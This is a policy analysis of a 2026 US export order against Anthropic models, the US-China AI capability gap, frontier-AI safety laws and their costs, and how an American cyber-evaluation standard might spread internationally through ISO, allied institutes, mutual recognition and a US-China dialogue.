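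Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, writes that African governments learned of the order from the news. She compares it with the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption and American companies sold foreigners weakened products. In her account, those restrictions failed partly because Europeans acted together and open-source alternatives appeared. She wants African governments to negotiate access as a bloc now, since building their own capacity could take five to ten years. She warns that switching to Chinese models would only replace one foreign dependency with another.

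### What changed by December 2026

Statements like these are weak evidence of what governments will do. On 18 June, while both models were still offline, Anthropic published details of a memorandum of understanding with the South Korean government. Korean officials were still willing to work with the company, whatever they thought of the US government.

India's reaction came closest to a change of policy. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government started work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure, to limit the effect of future restrictions. But India was already planning a larger budget for its national AI programme, so the order does not account for all of that spending. Domestic models also would not make India fully independent. Sarvam, the best-known Indian developer, trained its leading models on thousands of imported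 Nvidia chips, according to Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control*.

It is unclear whether any government moved contracts or users to Chinese open-weight models because of the order. Good evidence would be a procurement decision that cited the order, or a rise in the use of Chinese models that began after 12 June and exceeded the earlier trend. The effect would be hard to isolate because those models were already improving and cost less. Few organisations had anything to replace, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days.

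Access for European testers changed more visibly. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks. But Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Neither event has an established link to the June order. The British case may still matter more than the shutdown to a government deciding whether to rely on American developers, because the institute had tested Fable 5 only months earlier.

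### Security framing or a missing procedure

Lutnick's order was an export control and set no test that Anthropic could pass, so the anger it caused is little evidence of whether the EU or India would accept an American standard. The order does provide some evidence of how voluntary those standards are. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path in Trump's June order on advanced AI. If he used them, foreign customers would lose access along with the company.

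One explanation for the distrust is that the government had no published procedure. Kessler testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and that such letters did not need it. Two House Democrats and two House Republicans had already asked Lutnick which criteria he had applied and whether he had tested other models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they said the 2018 statute required. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it does so through a transparent process set out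 in law.

These critics mostly accept that frontier models raise security concerns, and several are American, so foreign nationality can't explain their complaint. The lack of a procedure better explains the general alarm.

The security framing explains the Commission's complaint better. A way around Fable 5's safeguards is as useful to a criminal in Ohio as to one in Warsaw, and a product-safety recall would have covered users in both places. Lutnick framed the danger as foreign intelligence services and used export law, so his order divided users by nationality, with no exception for allies. Publishing the rule in advance would not have changed that. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set out its country tiers in advance and put India in the second, and Business Today still cites it as an earlier sign of the danger of depending on American technology.

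The two causes also overlap, because national-security law gave Lutnick a power he could use in private. A review agency with deadlines and published findings, such as the one Rasser proposes, would supply much of the missing procedure. Answering Regnier's objection would also require a commitment that partners lose access to a model only when Americans lose it too.

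## What US-only rules would cost US developers

The June order kept two American models offline for 18 days. California's and New York's frontier-safety laws impose no waiting period before a release, but opponents say such laws could cause the United States to lose its lead. Whether they could depends on how long the lead is, what the laws require, and what China requires of its own developers.

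### How far ahead American models are

Analysts usually measure the US lead by how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

In April 2026 the center that is now CAISSI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind. For this estimate, CAISI (2026) treated models like students sitting the same exam. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

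p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The center found the values of θ and δ that best fitted all its results, then compared V4's capability with that of earlier American models. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported, V4 looked only two months behind. The center's estimate is probably closer to the truth. Although the center works for a government that wants to be ahead, it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results and included unpublished tests that DeepSeek could hardly have trained for.

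The lead looks smaller when measured by score. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent on one benchmark in October, based on scores of 83.4 and 81.1, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Neither percentage converts into months, because the last few points on a test can take much longer to gain than the first few.

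The lead also varies with the task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the best American models on cyber tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 also failed to take full control of the target software in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20.

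By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, because the United States had restricted their developers' access to rented chips and American companies had made distillation harder. Credible estimates for 2026 therefore range from a few months to about nine.

### Why the open-weight lag is a different quantity

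In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag on hacking tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it tested, matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks and a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. AISI warned against applying these results to other abilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a newer estimate of six to seven months for hacking.

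Such figures compare closed models with open-weight ones, though people sometimes quote them as the American lead over China. Some American models are open-weight, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max.

In Epoch's May data, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, ahead of Qwen 3.6 Max at 150.2 and gpt-oss-120b at 140.8. As long as the best open-weight model is Chinese, China's best model is at least as good, so China can't be further behind than open-weight models are on the same index and dates. Epoch's average lag for China is longer than four months, probably because it goes back to 2023.

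The lead over China is the relevant number for the competitive-disadvantage argument. The open-weight lag is more useful to network defenders, who can use it to estimate how long they have before anyone can download a model with a given hacking ability and strip out its safeguards. Both numbers usually leave out unreleased models, which may matter most in a race to automate research.

### What the American and European laws require

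California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has approved a frontier AI law too, SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that these laws and the EU's rules all require developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce the risks of their models. They differ more on outside checks and on how quickly developers must report a serious incident.

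| Law | Outside evaluation | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Optional, with the same disclosure | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Illinois SB 315 | Required | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
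| EU AI Act and code of practice | Required by the code, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

In California and New York, the main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's thresholds are lower, with basic duties on documentation and copyright starting at 10²³ operations and duties on systemic risk at 10²⁵. The EU's AI Office can also designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous.

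Penalties differ even more. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent of annual revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

None of these laws exempts foreign developers. The EU's Act generally requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The state laws define developers by their models and revenue, not by nationality. As written, these laws apply based on where a developer does business, which weakens the complaint that they bind only Americans.

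In practice, though, the thresholds exempt most Chinese developers. Epoch estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5 and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2, about a seventeenth and a twenty-fourth of the California threshold. Both are also below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, though Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁵, would exceed it. Some American models fall below California's threshold too. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to trigger the EU's heavier duties but not California's.

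Using Epoch's count, CSIS concludes that the revenue and compute tests together would cover only OpenAI and xAI. That is probably an undercount, since developers rarely disclose their compute and Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025. But critics are right that a Chinese company can offer a fairly capable model in California without the duties its American competitors have.

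Legislators have tried to close this gap. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS thinks this clause was a response to DeepSeek. Legislators dropped it, perhaps because developers could make small but dangerous models in other ways. A threshold based on capability would treat the countries more equally, but it would require testing the models first.

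### What compliance costs

There are few dollar estimates of what these laws cost frontier developers. The closest official figures come from a 2021 study for the European Commission led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. It estimated that a company without a quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. These figures apply to makers of high-risk AI products, such as hiring software, and a frontier developer would need more expensive experts.

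Suppose it needs 50 of them at $1 million a year each, which is a deliberately generous assumption. The total of $50 million would be 10 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but 0.25 per cent for one with $20 billion. Most of this work costs the same however many customers a model has, so smaller developers have more reason to complain than the leading companies, whose lead over China is at issue.

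The extra cost is also lower than the full cost of compliance, because developers already do some of what the laws require. CSIS cites a comparison by Oxford researchers that found considerable overlap between companies' own frameworks and the European code. It also cites a less favorable assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. The other four would presumably have to spend more to comply.

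Delay could cost developers more than paperwork does, but these laws cause little delay. California lets a developer publish its safety report on the day of release, and the EU doesn't require official approval before a model goes on sale. European privacy law has caused longer delays. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in about 180 countries in May 2023 but launched it in the EU only in July, after Ireland's data-protection regulator had raised concerns. Google went two months without EU users for Bard, but there is no sign that it stopped improving the model during the delay.

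### What China requires of Chinese developers

China's 2023 measures on generative AI are stricter than the American laws in one respect, because they generally require a new public chatbot to pass a test. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the test. The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, then checks the answers to at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 per cent of those answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones. A national standard based on this document replaced it in November 2025.

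Developers must also register many of these services with the authorities, who had accepted 302 by the end of 2024. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. Approval can take time. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August. The rules were new then, and Baidu may have needed some of that time to improve the product, but five months is much longer than the 30-day review that American companies worry about.

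The Chinese test is mainly about content. The risks it covers include threats to state power and "socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. A model could pass without being tested on whether it can help someone make a nerve agent. The 2023 measures also exempt research and services that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they do not restrict a laboratory that uses its best model internally. A government framework published in September 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is guidance and carries no penalties.

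Chinese developers' consumer products probably face more checks before release than American ones, but those checks would not slow the work that matters most to a military rival. If the US passed a law on automated research, China would have no known binding equivalent.

### RAND's models of enforcement

An American rule on protecting models from theft would be a different kind of burden, since it could help preserve the lead. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines seven American schemes for enforcing security standards in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and outlines four ways to do the same for AI. It ranks the burdens but does not estimate the cost of compliance in dollars.

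| Approach | Who must comply | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Highest |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Low to medium |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | None imposed |

Under government-enforced standards, Congress would turn the center into a regulator. Developers would fall into three tiers by training compute. Those below 10²³ operations would register their models and certify their own compliance with basic controls. Those between 10²³ and 10²⁶ would also need a security plan and a yearly audit. Those above 10²⁶ would have to show that they could keep out a hostile state's hackers, and government teams would try to break in.

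The example fines run from $100,000 for late reporting to $10 million for a critical failure, plus perhaps $5 million for each day it continues. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping the total at about 2 per cent of annual revenue. A company with annual revenue of $5 billion would reach its $100 million cap 18 days into a critical failure. After that, fines would give the company no further reason to hurry, and the regulator would have to rely on its power to suspend training or deployment. Suspending training is also the penalty most likely to slow research, but a developer can avoid it by fixing its security.

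The federal-use model costs less overall because developers can decline government work. Those that accept it would need an independent assessment, with stricter requirements for more sensitive data. Under industry certification, developers would write their own standards, which keeps costs down, but the RAND team expects weak incentives to join and probably weaker standards. The team also warns that fear of foreign competitors may discourage companies from joining. Self-regulation avoids the burden but leaves security uneven.

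The cheapest approaches are thus also the ones RAND expects to protect models least. Someone who fears Chinese theft of models should be willing to pay for more than voluntary certification.

### What delay does to a four-month lead

The earlier example of delay assumed a US lead of eight months. The table shows how many months of lead would remain if the United States were instead four months ahead, near the low end of the estimates, and Chinese developers kept their present pace.

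| Rule for American developers | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 30-day test before each release, research continues | at least 3.0 | at least 3.0 |
| Research slowed by 10 per cent | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 30-day test, research stops each time, three releases a year | 1.0 | −2.0 |

As in the earlier example, a 30-day test sets a developer back by at most one month if research continues during the test, and delays from successive tests don't accumulate. If research itself slows by 10 per cent, a year's work yields 10.8 months of progress. The developer then loses another 1.2 months every year, and a four-month lead is gone after 40 months.

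A delayed release would delay research only in some circumstances. A company that depends on sales to pay for its next training run might have to postpone the run. It would also wait longer to learn from customers how the model fails. If the test had to come before the company's own researchers could use the model, it would also slow any research that relies on the model. Legislators could avoid most of this last slowdown by requiring the test only before public release, but they would then leave dangers inside the laboratory untested.

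Losing one month matters when the lead is four months. Observers would struggle to detect the loss, though, because it is smaller than the six-month difference between CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 and the one implied by DeepSeek's own data. A standing limit on the pace of research is the case where the numbers support the competitive-disadvantage argument.

### Whether tested products sell better abroad

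Supporters of binding rules expect developers to recover some of the cost through exports, because foreign buyers should prefer products that a credible authority has tested. CSIS suggests that a federal law could increase trust in American technology around the world, but offers no data. Rasser's view that an AI certificate would help sales is also a prediction.

Surveys give it some support. For *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Queensland, working with KPMG, surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. Three in four said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had assurance mechanisms such as independent certification. Saying so didn't commit respondents to anything, however, and the survey didn't cover whether they would pay more or accept an American certificate.

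Procurement rules are better evidence that certificates can affect sales. From 2002 the US government required agencies to buy evaluated products for many national-security systems, so vendors that wanted the business had to obtain Common Criteria certificates. This shows that a buyer's requirement can affect sales, but not that trust in a certificate does. Foreign governments can't yet require an American certificate for frontier models because there isn't one.

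In the closest trade study, Joseph Clougherty and Michał Grajek (2008) used trade data from 1995 to 2002 to examine ISO 9000, a widely used certificate for quality management. The results are discouraging for the United States, because the certificate's spread increased exports from developing countries but had no measurable effect on exports from rich ones. A plausible reason is that a certificate helps most when buyers don't know the seller. OpenAI and Google are already famous, so a certificate might help them less than it would help an unknown developer in Vietnam or a Chinese one that buyers distrust.

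Current sales suggest that many buyers care a lot about price. UK AISI found that hacking tasks cost $12.50 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, counting only tasks that both models solved every time. The Business Times reports that cheap Chinese models are catching up with American ones in user numbers, a year after CAISI published its warnings about DeepSeek's security. Certification may still be decisive for a bank or hospital that must justify its choice to a regulator, but it probably won't sway a small software company that can get a Chinese model for a fortieth of the price.

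The claim about exports is reasonable but unproven. A government should be able to justify binding rules by the harm they prevent, and treat any extra sales as a bonus.

### Regulation and competitiveness in other industries

Economists have argued for decades about whether strict rules weaken the companies that follow them. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde proposed that well-designed environmental rules can push companies to innovate, and that the savings may exceed the cost of complying. They relied mostly on case studies, such as manufacturers that found cheaper processes when they had to stop using a polluting solvent. Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied that year that if such savings were common, companies would usually find them without being forced.

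Later studies separate a weak version of the Porter hypothesis, that regulation causes some innovation, from a strong version, that it leaves companies better off overall. Jaffe and Palmer (1997) found that when American industries spent 1 per cent more on complying with pollution rules, their research spending later rose by about 0.15 per cent, but they did not obtain more patents. Lanoie and colleagues (2011) surveyed about 4,200 facilities in seven rich countries and found that stricter rules led to more environmental research, which improved business performance, but not by enough to cover the cost of the rules. Their results support the weak version and count against the strong one.

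The costs of regulation can be substantial. Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson (2012) estimated that American air-quality rules reduced the productivity of polluting factories by about 4.8 per cent. A similar loss would matter to US AI developers in close competition with foreign ones. But a factory pays for its filters with every tonne it produces, whereas a developer tests a model once and can spread the cost over millions of customers.

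Europe's data-protection law is a closer comparison because it applies to software. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the law took effect in 2018, and the number of new apps fell by half. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology vendors soon after the law took effect, and that Google's relative share grew. The law hurt small companies most and helped at least one large American company. A frontier AI law with a high revenue threshold would spare small developers, but it might discourage companies from growing past the threshold.

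Congress imposed a much heavier rule on medicines in 1962, when it required drug companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced each year then fell by more than half, and he blamed most of the fall on the law. Other economists thought that scientific opportunities had also declined. The United States nevertheless remained a leading producer of new medicines, partly because foreign companies had to meet the same standard to sell in the world's largest drug market. American AI developers would lack that protection if compute thresholds continued to exempt most of their Chinese competitors.

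## How a US standard could become an international one

An American rule reaches developers who don't sell in the United States only if other governments adopt something like it. An American standard could spread abroad through four routes: the international committee that writes AI standards, the network of national AI institutes, agreements among allies to accept one another's test results, and the dialogue on AI that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026.

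Suppose CAISSI has a test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and wants other countries to use it. The test has four parts: the method (the rules on tools, attempts and scoring), the tasks (the practice networks and programs that the model attacks), the score for each model, and the threshold at which a government acts, for example by delaying a release. CAISSI could publish the method but would want to keep many of the tasks secret. Under the June order, the NSA sets the threshold and does not have to publish it.

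### The ISO/IEC committee on AI

The two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, write AI standards through a joint committee called JTC 1/SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country. The American member is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit that also runs the committee's secretariat. A panel of American companies, agencies and other interested groups works out the US position. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* describes government agencies as "one set of stakeholders among many" in this system, so CAISI would need support from American industry before any foreign delegate saw its test.

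In August 2024 the committee had 39 participating members, which must vote on drafts, and 26 observers, according to the policy paper *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). A draft normally goes through five stages.

| Stage | What happens | What the draft needs to go further |
|---|---|---|
| New proposal | A member proposes a standard | Two-thirds of participating members that vote, and at least five that promise to take part |
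| Working draft | Experts from those countries write the text | Agreement among the experts |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment | Consensus, or two-thirds of participating members that vote if consensus is in doubt |
| Draft international standard | Any national member of ISO or IEC may vote, over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
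| Final draft | A yes-or-no vote over eight weeks, which the committee can skip if the text needs no technical change | The same as the previous stage |

Abstentions don't count. If all 39 participating members voted on CAISSI's test, it would need 26 votes in favor. If the 26 observers also voted, 17 votes against would defeat it. The United States can't control votes in SC 42 because it has only one, the same as Malta. European countries hold well over a dozen of the participating seats, so they could probably block a text by voting together.

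A determined sponsor can still get its own text approved as an international standard. A national body may submit a finished text directly to the draft-standard vote through a process called the fast track. An industry group used this process for Office Open XML, Microsoft's document format. In September 2007 the format missed both thresholds for approval, with 17 of 32 participating members in favour and 18 of 69 votes against. After revisions it passed in March 2008, with 24 of 32 in favour and 10 of 71 against. Critics accused Microsoft of filling national committees with its business partners, and Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success. CAISI could try the fast track through ANSI, but foreign experts would then be voting on a text they had not helped write.

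The normal route is slow. Most projects have between 18 months and three years to finish, while developers replace frontier models within months. The 2024 policy paper adds that ISO committees respond to their members' proposals rather than setting an agenda, usually revise a standard only every five years, and put most standards behind a paywall. A testing method could remain useful over that timetable, but a list of tasks would be out of date before the final vote because models would already be solving all of them.

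The United States probably influences SC 42 most effectively by doing the early work. NIST is piloting "zero drafts", for which it picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments, publishes a draft and then submits the well-developed result to a standards body. One of the pilot's two topics is the testing and evaluation of AI. The first good draft shapes the later debate, and foreign bodies seldom object to an American one if they can change the text. NIST also gives Americans more combative advice, asking them to help form coalitions to "push back on ill-founded work".

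Current projects cover subjects close to frontier AI but not its most dangerous abilities. NIST contributes to a series on testing AI that includes two parts on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also works on standards for generative AI risks and for describing a system's capabilities, and it supplies the editor for a common data format for AI incident reports. A related project on the security of AI systems covers attacks on models, while CAISSI's test would cover attacks that models carry out. No project on NIST's list measures whether a model can break into a network or sets a level at which a developer must stop.

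NIST ranks testing methods and metrics among the urgent topics that committees can standardise now, but it puts test datasets in a lower-priority group that needs more scientific work. This suggests that a proposal for the cyber test's method alone would have a fair chance in SC 42, but that proposing the whole test would be premature.

### From an ISO standard to a European one

An ISO standard is voluntary, but it can acquire legal force in Europe. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard to support a law. If the Commission then cites that standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. The AI Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models as well as for high-risk products. Until one exists, developers of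 the most capable models can use the code of practice to show they comply.

CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards under agreements with ISO and IEC, and they have adopted SC 42's standard on AI terminology. But they began drafting a separate standard on quality management because ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company manage risks in light of its own objectives, while the AI Act is about people's health, safety and rights. They could likewise draft an alternative to an American cyber test that measured danger to a state's networks but not to the people who depend on them.

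The Commission's first request for AI standards, in 2023, covered high-risk systems such as hiring software. For CAISI's method to become a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to request one for frontier models, and the European standards bodies would have to choose the American text. Since 2022, EU law has reserved the main decisions on such standards to national standards bodies from the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area. American companies can send experts through their European subsidiaries but can't outvote the national bodies.

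Secrecy is an even greater obstacle here than at ISO. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in reading them. A standard with a classified annex would be hard to reconcile with that reasoning.

### The network of national institutes

Government institutes that test AI could agree on a method much faster. Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US institute was its first chair. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the US government had already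 done with its own institute. OpenAI's plan to build on these institutes also named Germany and India, which were not founding members in their own right.

The network has run three joint tests. In the first, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for academic knowledge, its tendency to make up answers, and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. In early 2025 a larger group tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu, and found that safeguards were somewhat weaker in languages other than English.

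The third test, in 2025, is the closest to CAISI's. Members tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Britain's institute led the part on cyberattacks, which drew its tasks from public benchmarks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the network's account of the work, is mainly about how to run such tests rather than which model did best. It names representatives from eight countries and the European Commission, but none from the United States. The allies have therefore started on a common method for cyber tests without depending on the United States to lead.

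That is good for the science but complicates the idea of a US-led standard. If CAISI offered a better method, British and Singaporean experts might well adopt it, because they would test it themselves, but they would also compare it with their own.

The network has no treaty, cannot make rules or require tests, and has no authority over developers. Each institute answers to its own government. Kenya's participation, for example, does not oblige Kenya to use a particular testing method or any developer to submit a model. The network can still develop shared testing practices, which other governments may copy and a member could later propose to SC 42. Its members include the governments that know most about the subject, but not China or most other countries.

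### How mutual recognition would work

Allies could agree to accept one another's test results. Under a mutual recognition agreement, each government names laboratories that it considers competent, usually after an accreditation body has checked them against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. The other governments then accept those laboratories' reports but keep their own rules. If Japan recognised CAISI's cyber results, it would apply its own threshold to the American score, and the developer would avoid a second round of tests.

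Mutual recognition agreements work unevenly even for familiar goods. The United States and the European Community signed one in 1998 that covered six sectors. The section on telecommunications equipment worked, but the one on electrical safety never did, because the two sides could not agree on who should approve the laboratories. For medicines, the American regulator did not recognise the factory inspectors of every EU country until 2019. The Common Criteria arrangement for computer security is a more encouraging precedent, but it also depends on years of contact between the agencies.

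Before accepting each other's scores, two laboratories need evidence that they measure the same thing. Measurement agencies commonly use a figure called the Eₙ score:

Eₙ = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results and U₁ and U₂ are their uncertainties, usually taken as about two standard errors. The results are compatible if Eₙ is between −1 and 1. Suppose CAISI and its Japanese counterpart each test the same model on a hacking task 200 times, and it succeeds in 18 per cent of the American runs and 12 per cent of the Japanese ones. The uncertainties are about 5.4 and 4.6 percentage points, so Eₙ is 0.84 and the results are compatible. If the percentages stayed the same after 1,000 attempts each, Eₙ would be about 1.9. Chance would probably not explain the gap, and the laboratories would have to find and resolve a difference in tools, instructions or scoring before either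 government relied on the other's results.

Developers can change an AI model's weights, filters or tools without changing its name, a problem that seldom arises with electrical goods. The report would have to identify the exact version and safeguards that the laboratory tested, and governments would have to agree on which changes require a new test. A certificate issued last month is of little use if the developer has since given the model better tools for writing exploits.

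Part of the legal basis already exists. The EU's AI Act lets assessment bodies from outside Europe check high-risk products if their country has an agreement with the EU. But recognition has to be mutual. Britain would expect the United States to accept results from Britain's AI Security Institute, and CAISI, which has been instructed to secure American dominance, is not obviously prepared to do that. Accepting those results seems a reasonable concession, given how much of the relevant expertise is British.

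### The dialogue with China

None of these arrangements among allies includes China, the main rival developer. Fortune's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September 2026 that the two governments had just held their first dialogue on AI. After Xi's state visit that week, they agreed to hold more and to set up a channel to warn each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which differ slightly. The White House called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange by November 2026, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised the exchange in November.

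On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is the closest thing to an opening for CAISSI's test. A week later, the governments still had not announced a date for a separate exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also had not said who would staff the channel or what would count as an incident.

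Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a session of the dialogue. Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), but he did not describe their content or give a timetable.

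Whether the promised exchange took place depends on what counts as an exchange. The presidents talked about AI within the month, and officials may have met privately, but there seems to be no public sign that the dialogue itself was held by the end of November.

Trump's position is also unclear. VOA reports that he said at the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A promise between two presidents is compatible with that, and it may be the only kind of international rule he would accept.

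Specialists mostly expect the dialogue to produce warnings before tests. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would quickly send anything involving nuclear command systems to both leaders.

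Triolo adds that each government would first need a domestic system that requires its leading companies to report serious incidents. The US has no such federal requirement, though several states have passed one. If an American company's AI agent broke into a hospital in Chengdu and the company told nobody, Washington could not warn Beijing because it would not know. In this case, the US would need to pass a binding rule for its developers before making the agreement with China, rather than wait for the agreement.

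Bureaucracy is another problem. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, at least nine American agencies and offices help govern frontier AI, but none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for diplomacy with China on reducing AI risks. A Chinese official who wanted to discuss the cyber test might not know whether to call CAISI, the NSA or the Treasury. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular meetings between technical experts from the relevant agencies instead of a negotiation in which each side trades concessions.

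The two countries are unlikely to share hacking tasks, because doing so would reveal which skills each finds useful or frightening. They could share an incident reporting format and a severity scale. Both belong to SC 42, which is already working on a data format for incident reports, so they could adopt a committee text without either having to accept the other's.

### Three membership models compared

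The 2024 policy paper compares three groups of countries that might write safety standards with help from AI institutes. The first is the original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, which ten countries and the EU made at an AI summit in May 2024. This group resembles the institutes' network but includes Germany and Italy and leaves out Kenya. The second includes China, either with these allies or with the United States alone. The third is the membership of SC 42. The paper rates each group on responsiveness (how quickly it can write and revise standards), legitimacy (how many of the affected countries and groups take part and endorse the result) and expertise in AI.

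| Model | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Globally inclusive (SC 42) | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

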